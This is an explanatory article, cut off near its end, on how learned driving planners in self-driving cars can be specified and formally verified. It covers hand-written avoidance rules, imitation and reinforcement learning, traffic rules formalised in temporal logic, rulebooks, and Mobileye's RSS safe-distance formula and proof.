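# Specifying and Verifying Learned Planning Software in Self-Driving Cars

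## What does a learned driving planner do, and what would it mean to verify it?

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates. The part that decides where the car goes next is the planner. Several times a second, it produces a trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, which the rest of the system carries out. For a long time, engineers wrote planners by hand, as rules and formulas for scoring trajectories. A learned planner is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings (its weights) come from training on data, so nobody has written out its behavior line by line. Before such a car drives in traffic, engineers want to know that it will behave acceptably. The strongest assurance is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set.

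### From sensors to steering

The traditional design splits driving into four stages. Kikot (2023), writing from Sber Automotive Technologies, which has a fleet of about 300 automated vehicles, describes them in *Spatial Intelligence of a Self-driving Car and Rule-Based Decision Making*. Perception combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a digital picture of road users, obstacles and traffic lights. Prediction generates several possible future paths for each road user. Planning computes a trajectory from this information, the map, the local traffic rules and the car's own position. Control turns the trajectory into steering and speed commands and corrects the car when it strays.

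The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) divides planning into three layers. At the top, route planning chooses the streets. Below it, a behavioural layer picks a strategy, such as changing lanes, and motion planning then turns that strategy into a path and speeds that the car can physically follow. The lower two layers are harder than route planning.

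### A double-parked van, by hand-written rules

Suppose a delivery van stands double-parked, half across the lane. Should the car wait behind it or go round?

Autoware, an open-source driving software project, publishes its rules for this case. The Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* begins by filtering. Has the object stopped? (By default, anything that exceeds one metre per second for more than a second counts as moving.) Is it close to a traffic light or crosswalk, where a queue is likelier than a parked vehicle? How far from the centre of the lane does it stand? If the van passes the filter, geometry takes over. The car must leave at least 0.7 metres beside a parked vehicle, against 0.2 metres beside one that has merely stopped, because doors open and people climb out. The length of road needed to move sideways follows from the car's speed v, the sideways shift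 l and a limit j on lateral jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes:

d = 4v · ∛(l / 2j)

At 10 metres per second, with a shift of 1.5 metres and an illustrative jerk limit of 0.5 metres per second cubed, d is about 46 metres. The module also allows time for the indicator to blink before the shift, checks the neighbouring lane, and keeps the car behind the van if that lane is busy.

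A reader can see both what these rules cover and what they miss. When a van is stopped in the middle of the lane, the rules cannot tell whether it is parked or waiting in traffic, so a human operator has to decide. When another vehicle approaches after the car has begun to swing out, the module has no response. Kikot ran into the first problem too. The rule "drive around everything that does not move" worked on quiet private sites but caused pointless lane changes in dense city traffic, where cars in a queue also stand still. One alternative was to mark every parking place on the map and leave the remaining cases to a remote operator. Sber was also developing a learned solution.

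Adding exceptions helps, up to a point. *Connecting the Dots* (2023) ranks its rules so that a car may cross a dashed line on its left only if an object stands less than 20 metres ahead and no oncoming vehicle is closer than 50 metres. The 50-metre limit is the same at any speed. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, close that distance in under two seconds, which is hardly enough time to pass a van. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) handles conflicts by giving up lower-ranked rules first, and in the paper's example of a double-parked vehicle, it finds a path within the lane that breaks none of the rules. In either design, an engineer can read the rules and fix a flawed one, but a learned planner has no such rules to read.

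### The same van, by a learned planner

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) is an early and unusually candid account of a learned planner at Waymo. The network received a stack of top-down images showing lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the intended route, the car's recent positions, and other road users drawn as boxes. It returned ten future positions, 0.2 seconds apart. It has no written rule about vans, doors or clearance, so whether the car goes round a van depends on the network's learned weights.

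The network's weights came from imitation learning, in which engineers record human driving and training adjusts the network until its trajectory matches the human one. Bansal and colleagues used about 60 days' worth of continuous driving, but this was not enough for the network to get past a parked car reliably. In 20 simulated approaches, at four locations and five starting speeds, the network trained by imitation alone hit the car about half the time and got stuck behind it in some other runs.

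The cause is that small errors carry the car into positions human drivers rarely occupied. The network has few examples of these positions, so the errors grow. The network can also learn shortcuts that make the problem worse. If it receives the car's recent motion, for example, it can learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. That works on recordings of humans but fails once the network is driving. The remedy was to add training examples with the car pushed up to half a metre off its path, penalise overlap with other objects and the road edge, and switch off the imitation target for a random half of the examples. The improved network collided in 10% of the parked-car runs. Some of those approaches were so fast that the car may not have had room to steer round, so the figure is more useful for comparison than as a safety rating.

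The same experiment showed that open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a trajectory for a recorded scene and evaluators measure how far it is from what the human driver did, but the car never follows it. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it and other road users do next. The purely imitating network scored better than the improved one on 10,000 recorded examples but drove much worse in closed loop. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that matching recorded trajectories is weak evidence of competence, because it cannot show whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes.

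Reinforcement learning, the other main training method, exposes the planner to those mistakes during training. The planner acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for outcomes such as progress and a penalty for others such as collisions. Training then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Guan and colleagues find reinforcement learning less common than imitation and most useful as an addition to it. Engineers choose the examples for imitation or the reward for reinforcement learning, and training produces the behaviour. Imitation copies bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, along with good ones, and a reward can omit something its designers cared about.

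### Three forms of learned planner

ChauffeurNet was a learned module inside a pipeline, so an engineer could inspect the boxes that went in and the trajectory that came out. But the planner never received anything that the perception system left out.

An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. Guan and colleagues point out that many such models still build maps and object lists internally, but are end-to-end because training tunes these parts for the final driving task. This design loses less information at hand-designed interfaces, but makes it harder for engineers to find the part that failed. The input is also much larger. Even a small camera image of 448 by 280 pixels has over 125,000 pixels, and a proof about the model's behaviour has to account for all of them.

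A vision-language-action model adds written reasoning. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and then produces a trajectory of about six seconds. Its training data draw on a fixed list of driving decisions. One of these, the "out-of-lane nudge", fits the van exactly. The car briefly and deliberately crosses the lane line to gain clearance, then returns. Nvidia trained the model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, partly to reward agreement between the explanation and the trajectory. Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning improved this agreement by 37%.

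Any proof of safe driving has to concern the trajectory itself, not the sentence the planner writes alongside it. If the text reads "nudge left around the van", a simple program could check that the car goes left, but *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to rely on the text as a specification. Alpamayo-1.5, a later model that also went through reinforcement learning, ended up on the side it had named in 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would produce. The measure can understate agreement on nudges, since it looks only at where the trajectory ends, and a car that has already returned to its lane may show almost no sideways movement. Another model, AutoVLA, scored 187 out of 202 on a different set of scenes, but even that does not show that the text determines the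 trajectory. When the researchers rewrote AutoVLA's reasoning to call for a different manoeuvre, the trajectory moved less than when they simply deleted the text.

### Specification, verification, validation and testing

People use the terms specification, verification, validation and testing loosely. A specification is a precise statement of what behaviour is allowed or required, such as "keep at least 0.7 metres from any parked vehicle while passing it". Verification establishes whether the planner meets that specification. Validation checks whether the specification is the right one, for instance whether 0.7 metres is enough if a parked van's door swings fully open. Testing runs the planner on selected cases, so it can reveal a violation but can't rule out violations in other cases.

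Learned software makes formal verification especially hard. *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance for a University of York programme on safe autonomy, explains that conventional methods work out what a program does from its design and source code. A neural network's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The proof tools also need a requirement in mathematical form, and nobody has a formula for "this image contains a van". The guidance is several years old, but Guan and colleagues still describe formal verification of end-to-end driving as far less developed than benchmark testing. Their survey covers published work, so companies may know more than it shows.

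The main worry is that the planner will make an unsafe decision, such as driving into the van, and a proof that the computer runs its program correctly would not rule that out. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving-technology company Mobileye, distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are sound when everything works.

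### What a guarantee has to state

No planner can guarantee that its car will never crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing to prevent the collision. They therefore aim to prove a narrower property, that the car never *causes* an accident, and they need assumptions about how other drivers behave.

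Every guarantee consists of a property, a set of situations, and assumptions about the world, whether stated or not. For the van, the property might be the 0.7-metre clearance. The situations might be every approach speed up to 40 km/h and every position of the van that leaves three metres of free road. The assumptions might be that perception locates the van's edge to within ten centimetres, that the steering responds normally, and that the van stays where it is. If the van pulls out, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to this street, because one of its assumptions has failed.

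The set of situations usually starts from the operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to drive. A maker can describe that domain in ordinary words, but a proof needs variables and ranges, so somebody has to decide what "light rain" means in numbers. It is easy to cheat by shrinking the set or adding assumptions until the proof goes through. For example, a proof of safe passing on an otherwise empty road may be correct but nearly useless.

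### Three ways a situation can be new

"A situation nobody foresaw" can mean quite different things, and they are not equally hard.

The mildest case is a new value of a known factor. Engineers tested the car passing the van at 30 and 40 km/h, and today it arrives at 37. This is often harmless, but not always. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested a lane change at various speeds and distances, using the autopilot built into CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. At two lower speeds, collisions occurred around the distance to the arriving vehicle at which the autopilot switched from waiting to changing lanes. At two higher speeds, it never changed lanes. A tester who tried only one short distance and one long one could have missed the collisions. Proof is most useful for this kind of gap, because a theorem about every speed from 0 to 40 km/h includes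 the speeds nobody tested.

A planner may also encounter a new combination of familiar factors, such as a van, low sun, wet cobbles and a cyclist overtaking on the left. Ten factors with five settings each give almost ten million combinations. Nvidia lists such combinations among the cases where earlier driving models struggle. A proof can cover combinations that no one has tested, provided that the set of situations being verified includes them, the computation is feasible, and someone has specified what the car should do when two requirements conflict.

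The last kind is something no one listed. Suppose a cable hangs from the van across the free half of the road. ChauffeurNet's input had boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, so unless perception turned the cable into one of those, the planner would receive an empty lane, and a proof about its response to boxes would not cover the cable. A camera-based model would at least receive the pixels, but a specification written in terms of vehicles and people would still leave the cable out. A broader property, such as "never drive through anything solid", does cover it, but only if the sensors register every solid thing, and the hard part is then justifying that assumption.

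Whether anyone can specify and prove a learned planner's behaviour in advance therefore depends on what is new about the situation. For new values, it depends on whether proof methods can handle networks of the size that cars use. For new combinations, it also depends on whether anyone can write down the right behaviour for all of them. For situations no one listed, it depends on whether a property broad enough to apply rests on assumptions that hold on a real road. There is also the question of what should protect people when those assumptions fail.

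## Can good driving be written down as a specification?

Mobileye points out in its safety methodology that engineers can say exactly what a perception mistake is, but planning mistakes are harder to define. If the perception system misses a car ahead, any two people looking at the scene will agree that it failed. But they may disagree about whether a self-driving car should yield at an intersection or take the right of way. One may think waiting is safer, while the other thinks it is safer to go and keep traffic moving. They see the same cars in the same places but expect different outcomes, and people often judge such decisions only after an accident, when the outcome is known.

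Unlike reducing perception errors, making a self-driving car more cautious does not always improve it. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides. A child on a fast electric bike could ride out of any gap, so the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop in time. No human drives like that, and a car that did would block the street.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran into the same problem in training. They gave two driving models extra training on simulated scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. They paired each scene with a matching one without the pedestrian, where the right response is to slow a little and carry on. The share of test scenes without a predicted collision rose from 26% to 58% for one model and from 39% to 77% for the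 other. When the researchers left the pedestrian-free scenes out of the training data, the share reached 94%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. That model would have scored higher under a specification that covered only collisions.

Mobileye wants regulators to define how much risk is reasonable. Speed limits already partly do this, but the law also contains phrases like "drive according to road conditions", which no computer can check until they are defined more precisely.

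### A stop sign in temporal logic

Traffic law is still a natural place to start because it is already written down. Researchers translate it into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at which times. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) does this for five German intersection rules. It draws on the traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers, and replaces vague requirements with definite ones. It then defines building blocks, such as "a stop line is in front of the car", in terms of positions, speeds and map data.

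For a stop sign, the German text requires the driver to stop and give way. The stopping half becomes this formula:

G( (passing the line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) ⇒ O( G[0, 3 s] (line just ahead ∧ standstill) ) )

G means "at every moment", O "at some earlier moment", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", and ⇒ "if … then". So whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign, and no working traffic light controls the intersection, it must earlier have stood still for three seconds with the line less than one metre ahead. "Standstill" means a speed of no more than 0.1 metres per second, which allows for measurement error. The researchers chose these numbers themselves. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* requires its planner to wait only one second at a stop sign, so a car that waited two seconds would obey that rule but break this one.

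Giving way takes more work to formalise because it depends on what counts as endangering another driver. In the formalisation, a car in the shared part of the intersection endangers another vehicle if it makes the other vehicle brake at 1 metre per second squared or more from within 15 metres, or if the other vehicle will arrive there within a second. Mobileye's two observers could still disagree about whether to go, but the formula gives one answer because somebody chose the thresholds.

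Maierhofer and colleagues then checked recorded traffic from two German intersections against their rules. About 90% of the vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of those vehicles never passed the stop sign, which an if-then rule counts as compliance. Roughly a fifth or more of the drivers who faced the sign must therefore have broken the rule. Most of the offenders rolled through at low speed, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

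So far the verdict is yes or no. Signal temporal logic, which *ScenicRules* (2026) uses for its driving benchmark, also gives a number, called robustness. Each basic condition is an inequality, and its margin is the amount by which the car meets or misses it. Take a simpler version of the rule, in which the car's speed must fall below 0.1 metres per second at some moment in the last metre before the line. One good moment is enough, so the score is the largest margin over that metre:

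score = max (0.1 − v)

A car whose lowest speed was 1.2 metres per second scores 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1. A car that drives straight through at 8 metres per second scores −7.9, and one that stops completely scores +0.1. For a rule that has to hold all the time, such as a speed limit, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. A positive score means the car kept the rule, as *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains.

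The score therefore separates a slight violation from a flagrant one, so software can try to improve it. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses robustness in a method for repairing planned trajectories that break a traffic rule. But the score measures distance from the rule, not danger. Rolling through at 1.2 metres per second scores −1.1 whether the road is empty at night or a cyclist is crossing in front.

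### An officer waves the car through

If a police officer at the intersection waves the car past the stop sign, and the car obeys and crosses the line at 3 metres per second, it scores −2.9. That is worse than the score of the driver who rolled through for no reason.

The formula needs only a small change: an engineer adds "and no officer is waving the car through" to the "if" part, and the rule no longer applies when an officer is doing so. But this condition is harder to evaluate than the others, which all reduce to positions, speeds, signs and lines on a map. The car has to tell an officer from a pedestrian hailing a taxi, work out whether the gesture is for this car or the one behind, and notice if the officer changes their mind. Mobileye's contrast between perception and planning is less clear here, since two careful people might well disagree about whom the officer meant.

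Maierhofer and colleagues leave out officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, buses and rail vehicles, and assume an unobstructed view of the intersection. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on conflicting traffic rules, ranks officers above traffic lights, signs and road markings, but below pedestrian safety and emergency vehicles. That ranking determines what the car should do once it knows an officer is directing it. For example, a wave from an officer would not justify driving at a child on the crossing.

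### Vague terms and exceptions

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined". Court rulings can sometimes help make them precise. For example, German law requires a "sufficient" distance to the car in front. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes how researchers defined this distance using court interpretations and a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h that is 50 metres, which the car covers in 1.8 seconds. Other projects in the survey take their thresholds from recorded human driving, or allow speeds up to 5% over the limit to match how the authorities enforce it.

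Each such choice can add something that is not in the law. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) formalises the British Highway Code's advice on following distance. It multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. If fog has a factor of 1.5 and ice a factor of 2, the formula doubles the distance on ice, with or without fog. This may be a sensible simplification, but it is an engineer's interpretation of the Highway Code.

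Exceptions make traffic rules harder to specify. At a red light, a driver must stop before the line, but may have to cross it to let an ambulance through. In *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Manas and Paschke put this exception in the "then" part of the rule, so the car must either stop before the line or cross it with a priority vehicle behind. The printed formula has no condition for the siren or blue light, which they left out for brevity, or for whether the cross traffic has stopped. A usable version would need both. Their monitor took about 2.7 seconds on average to evaluate a rule, which is too long for a car that replans several times a second, so they suggest running the exception check only in certain situations, such as when a priority vehicle is present.

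Even a rule as short as "do not cross the solid line" needs a definition of crossing that settles whether a tyre on the paint counts. When a stalled vehicle blocks the lane, most people would expect a careful driver to cross the line. An engineer can add an exception for that case, but the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

### Ranking the rules

Engineers can rank the rules instead of adding exceptions, as in some of the hand-written planners described earlier. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a general form of this approach for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns a violation score to an outcome, with zero for full compliance. The score for speeding, for instance, can be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess speed. For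 a collision with a person, it can be the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that braking still lowers the score when the car can no longer avoid the collision.

The rules then have priorities. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose an obstacle stands in the lane and the car has four possible trajectories:

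| Violation score | a: stay behind it | b: squeeze past within the lane | c: cross the line | d: cross the line and swing wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Too close to the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of path | shortest | second | third | longest |

The rule against taking a blocked path ranks highest, and the rule favoring a short path ranks lowest. If the engineers leave the two middle rules, lane keeping and clearance, unranked, trajectory b beats a, and c beats both d and a, but the rules don't determine whether b or c is better. The specification leaves that choice to whoever builds the planner. Ranking the two rules settles it without an exception for stalled vehicles, since the car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and crosses the line if clearance does.

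The drawback of a strict ranking is that it allows no trade-offs between rules. If clearance ranks highest, a trajectory that goes far over the line ranks above one that passes a centimetre too close. Engineers can give two rules equal rank and add their scores, but then they have to choose the weights.

The ranking can also reflect a moral judgement that many people would dispute. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the object. If the car followed the same ranking strictly, it would choose a severe crash that was someone else's fault over a slight one that was its own. Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations should ideally set such priorities after public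 debate.

Scoring a trajectory against a rulebook also requires a forecast of how other road users will react. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a car approaching a group of pedestrians on the pavement. If the car slows down as a precaution, some of them may take it as an invitation to cross where there is no crosswalk. The rulebook includes a rule about keeping traffic moving, but choosing a speed still depends on how likely each reaction is, which can't be derived from the rules.

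### How much of the law researchers have formalised

Manas and colleagues find that most projects handle only a subset of traffic rules, such as those for motorway driving or basic traffic signals. They call the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction daunting. Esterle and colleagues covered dual carriageways. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, covers interstates, which have no pedestrians or crossing traffic.

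*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger recent efforts, provides automatic checkers for 34 Russian traffic signs. On average, 92% of the signs have an equivalent in the other countries compared that follow the same international convention. The benchmark leaves out warning signs, restrictions that depend on the time of day or type of vehicle, and every rule that has no sign. It also assumes that the car reads each sign correctly, and it does not systematically test several rules at once.

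A long list of rules can look more complete than it is. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 ranked rules. Two of them, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no trajectory can violate. Two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive, which is neither a legal nor a safety requirement. The paper discloses this, but a report saying only that a planner "satisfied 25 rules" would mislead readers.

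### Letting the data be the specification

Because rules are so hard to write, one alternative is to use good human driving as the standard. Millions of drivers deal with officers, ambulances and stalled vans without consulting a formula, and a network trained on their behaviour might learn conventions that aren't written into law.

In the slide presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, object that imitation favours "common & incorrect" behaviour over "rare & correct" behaviour. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded drivers roll through a stop sign and 30 stop. The likeliest trajectory is then a rolling stop, and a million more recordings with the same proportions will only reinforce that prediction. The same applies to cutting into queues. Mobileye sells a design built around explicit safety formulas,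 so it has a commercial reason to make this argument, but the argument follows from the training objective.

The usual measure of success, closeness to the recorded trajectory, can hide the problem. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a rolling stop may score well by this measure, while a proper stop made slightly late scores worse. The paper therefore counts roll-throughs separately and checks whether the car sets off again afterwards. Driving logs make the problem worse because, according to *RedLight-VLA* (2026), most frames show a car keeping its lane at nearly constant speed, which gives a network few examples of stopping for a light or pulling away from one.

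Smirnova and colleagues ran ordinary planners in simulation and counted the cases in which the car both obeyed the sign and reached its destination. The planners did both in between 2.9% and 9.0% of cases. The test was partly unfair, because the planners had no explicit access to the sign rules and some were simple hand-written programs. The researchers then trained one of the learned planners further on trajectories that obeyed the signs, and gave it the signs as input. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. It broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of runs, and in most of its remaining failures it obeyed the sign but never reached the destination. When the researchers hid the identity of the signs, its success rate on a sample of the same scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the planner was using that information.

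Luo and colleagues had similar success with stop signs. The share of cases in which the car stopped before the line rose from 10% to 90% for one model and from 0% to 67% for another. When they started from the models they had already trained to handle hidden pedestrians, the share rose only to 60% and 36%.

A learned planner can therefore acquire rare, correct behaviour from correct examples. Luo and colleagues generated these examples with a rule-based program. Smirnova and colleagues added explicit constraints to existing planners, such as hard braking before a stop line, and kept the best runs that broke no rule. In both cases, someone had to write down what a proper stop is before a planner could learn it from the data.

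### Rewards, raters and language models

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz note that chatbot developers faced the same difficulty. Internet text contains many answers that are common but bad, so developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training favours those they prefer. The reply to Mobileye's objection is that driving software can be trained the same way, because people recognise good driving when they see it, even if they cannot define it.

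A hand-written reward is the simplest kind of specification, and a planner trained on one tends to learn what its designers chose to reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) studied a planner that learned by driving among copies of itself, with no reward for yielding at stop lines. Hiding the stop lines changed its yielding in only one of 63 test scenarios. It had no reward for dealing with pedestrians either, yet it yielded to 85% of those who were moving and 39% of those who were waiting. The planner therefore learned some yielding that its reward didn't specify, but not reliably enough to count as following a rule.

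Human ratings can capture more than comparison with a single human drive, because waiting behind a van and going round it can both earn high marks. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo's collection of difficult driving scenes, trained raters pick three different trajectories for each scene and score each out of ten, deducting points for faults. According to *MTR-VP* (2025), a planner's trajectory then gets the score of the nearest rated one if it is close enough, and a much lower score if it is not. This method still penalises a good trajectory that resembles none of the three.

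Software can also judge driving. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to interpret a scene and decide which rule-based checks apply. A fixed formula lacks roughly this kind of judgement at the officer's intersection. One test used 862 pairs of trajectories, with preferences proposed by GPT-4 and verified by humans. The researchers first removed cases without a clear preference. This is reasonable for comparing scoring methods, but it excludes the cases in which two careful people disagree, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles them.

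Other projects have language models look up the relevant law and interpret it for the planner, for example when a school bus is flashing its lights. Manas and colleagues see promise in this for cars that cross borders, but warn that the models can invent rules, misread exceptions and contradict themselves. They describe a safer option, in which lawyers write the rules in a restricted form of English and software translates them into temporal logic in a fixed way.

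It is also unclear what the judges should prefer. A car that never edges forward at a four-way stop might wait forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness. Some researchers have suggested letting automated cars speed mildly or make rolling stops, as people do. Manas and colleagues regard this tension between lawful and natural driving as unresolved. If the judges reward smooth traffic, preference training could bring back the rolling stops it was meant to remove.

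Using a learned judge also limits what can be proved. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on many scored trajectories for each scene instead of one human drive, and acknowledges that their validity "remains tied to the evaluator". A proof about such a planner could show at most that its trajectories score well. Someone would still have to show that the scores are right in scenes nobody has rated.

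Censi and colleagues propose keeping written safety rules at the top of the rulebook and using data to set lower-ranked details, such as how much room local drivers leave when they pass an obstacle. They argue that even malicious data could not then compromise safety. That holds only if the top-ranked rules capture safety and the car can check them from things it measures well, such as positions and speeds. Mobileye's RSS formulas are an attempt to supply such rules.

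## What does a provable safe-distance rule guarantee, and under which assumptions?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The law requires anyone whose actions could harm others to take "reasonable" care, but the term is vague, and courts usually decide what was reasonable after the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that nobody could drive while preparing for the worst that every other road user could do. Human drivers instead assume that others will misbehave only within limits, and RSS puts numbers on those limits.

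The formulas make five common-sense rules precise:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can prevent a crash without causing another, do it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation of the law that matches human judgement, lets the car drive normally and takes little computation to check. The second requirement rules out some interpretations that sound safe. If a car could change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust, for example, it might never leave its lane in dense traffic.

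### How far behind is far enough?

Take two cars in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. The rear car needs time to react, and when it does brake, it may brake less sharply than the car ahead. The gap between them has to absorb all of this. RSS sets the minimum gap at

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f))

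| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time before the rear car brakes | 0.5 s |
| a | hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_r | least braking the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² |
| b_f | hardest braking the front car applies | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ at its current speed and another ½·a·ρ² because it may be accelerating. The next term is the distance it needs to stop from that higher speed. The front car also moves forward while it stops, so the formula subtracts its stopping distance. The "max" keeps the result from going below zero.

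In the example, the rear car must stay about 40.4 metres behind (10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25), slightly more than the 36 metres that the German rule of thumb gives at this speed.

The result depends heavily on the two braking values. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the distance would be 65.4 metres. If ice halves the braking of the rear car alone, the distance is 95.5 metres. If ice halves the braking of both cars, the distance is only 70.5 metres, because the front car also slides further. A faster response has a smaller effect. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians, gives an example with the same acceleration and braking limits but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which would shorten the distance to 34.1 metres.

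### The proper response and the proof

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than d, and the rear car must then make a proper response. For up to ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again. If it is stopped in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions has two parts. The first covers a single braking episode that begins with a gap of at least d. The rear car brakes less sharply than the front car, so once the rear car is faster, the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end. The cars are apart at the beginning, and d is large enough that they are also apart at the end, so they can't touch in between.

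The second part extends this to a whole journey by induction, which means showing that the start is safe and that each safe stretch leads to another:

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. From any moment when the gap is safe, it either stays safe for good or becomes unsafe at some later moment. If it stays safe, there is no collision, because the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
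3. If it becomes unsafe, the rear car responds properly from that moment. By the first part of the proof, it doesn't hit the front car.
4. The episode ends when the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car waits until the gap is safe before it moves, so either way the argument returns to step 2.

Hasuo emphasises that the safe-distance rule replaces a question about the future with a condition the car can check from current positions and speeds. The argument doesn't depend on how the planner chose its trajectory. The rule therefore places no restriction on a learned planner while the gap is safe, and an engineer can use the condition to switch to a more cautious planner when it isn't.

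The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_f and does not roll backwards. It does not cover Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly.

### Lanes, junctions and hidden children

Cars also collide sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance in much the same way. It must be large enough for both cars to drift towards each other for the response time, then bring their sideways speed to zero, with a small margin left between them. A situation counts as dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. Two cars side by side on a motorway are too close lengthways, but that is harmless as long as neither drifts. If one drifts and makes the sideways gap unsafe, the proper response is to stop drifting, and neither car has to brake.

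At junctions, RSS gives one route priority. A car on the main road may drive normally as long as the car on the side road can still stop before entering. But a car with priority must still brake for an obstacle if there is room to stop. For example, a driver whose light has just turned green has to brake for a car stuck in the middle of the junction.

RSS treats pedestrians the same way, with different numbers. On a residential street they have priority, and the car must be able to stop outside a circle of about half a metre around someone standing still. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car has priority and may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when it is too late to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS.

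The guarantee depends even more on assumptions where the car can't see. A building at a corner could always hide a car that is approaching fast enough to make pulling out dangerous, so a driver who allowed for every speed would never pull out. RSS therefore sets a limit on how fast a hidden road user may reasonably be moving. Likewise, the car may assume that no child will dart out from behind a parked van faster than a set limit. Whether the car passes the van at 15 or 40 km/h depends on that limit, which someone has to choose and which the proof doesn't show to be right.

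### Why the check stays cheap

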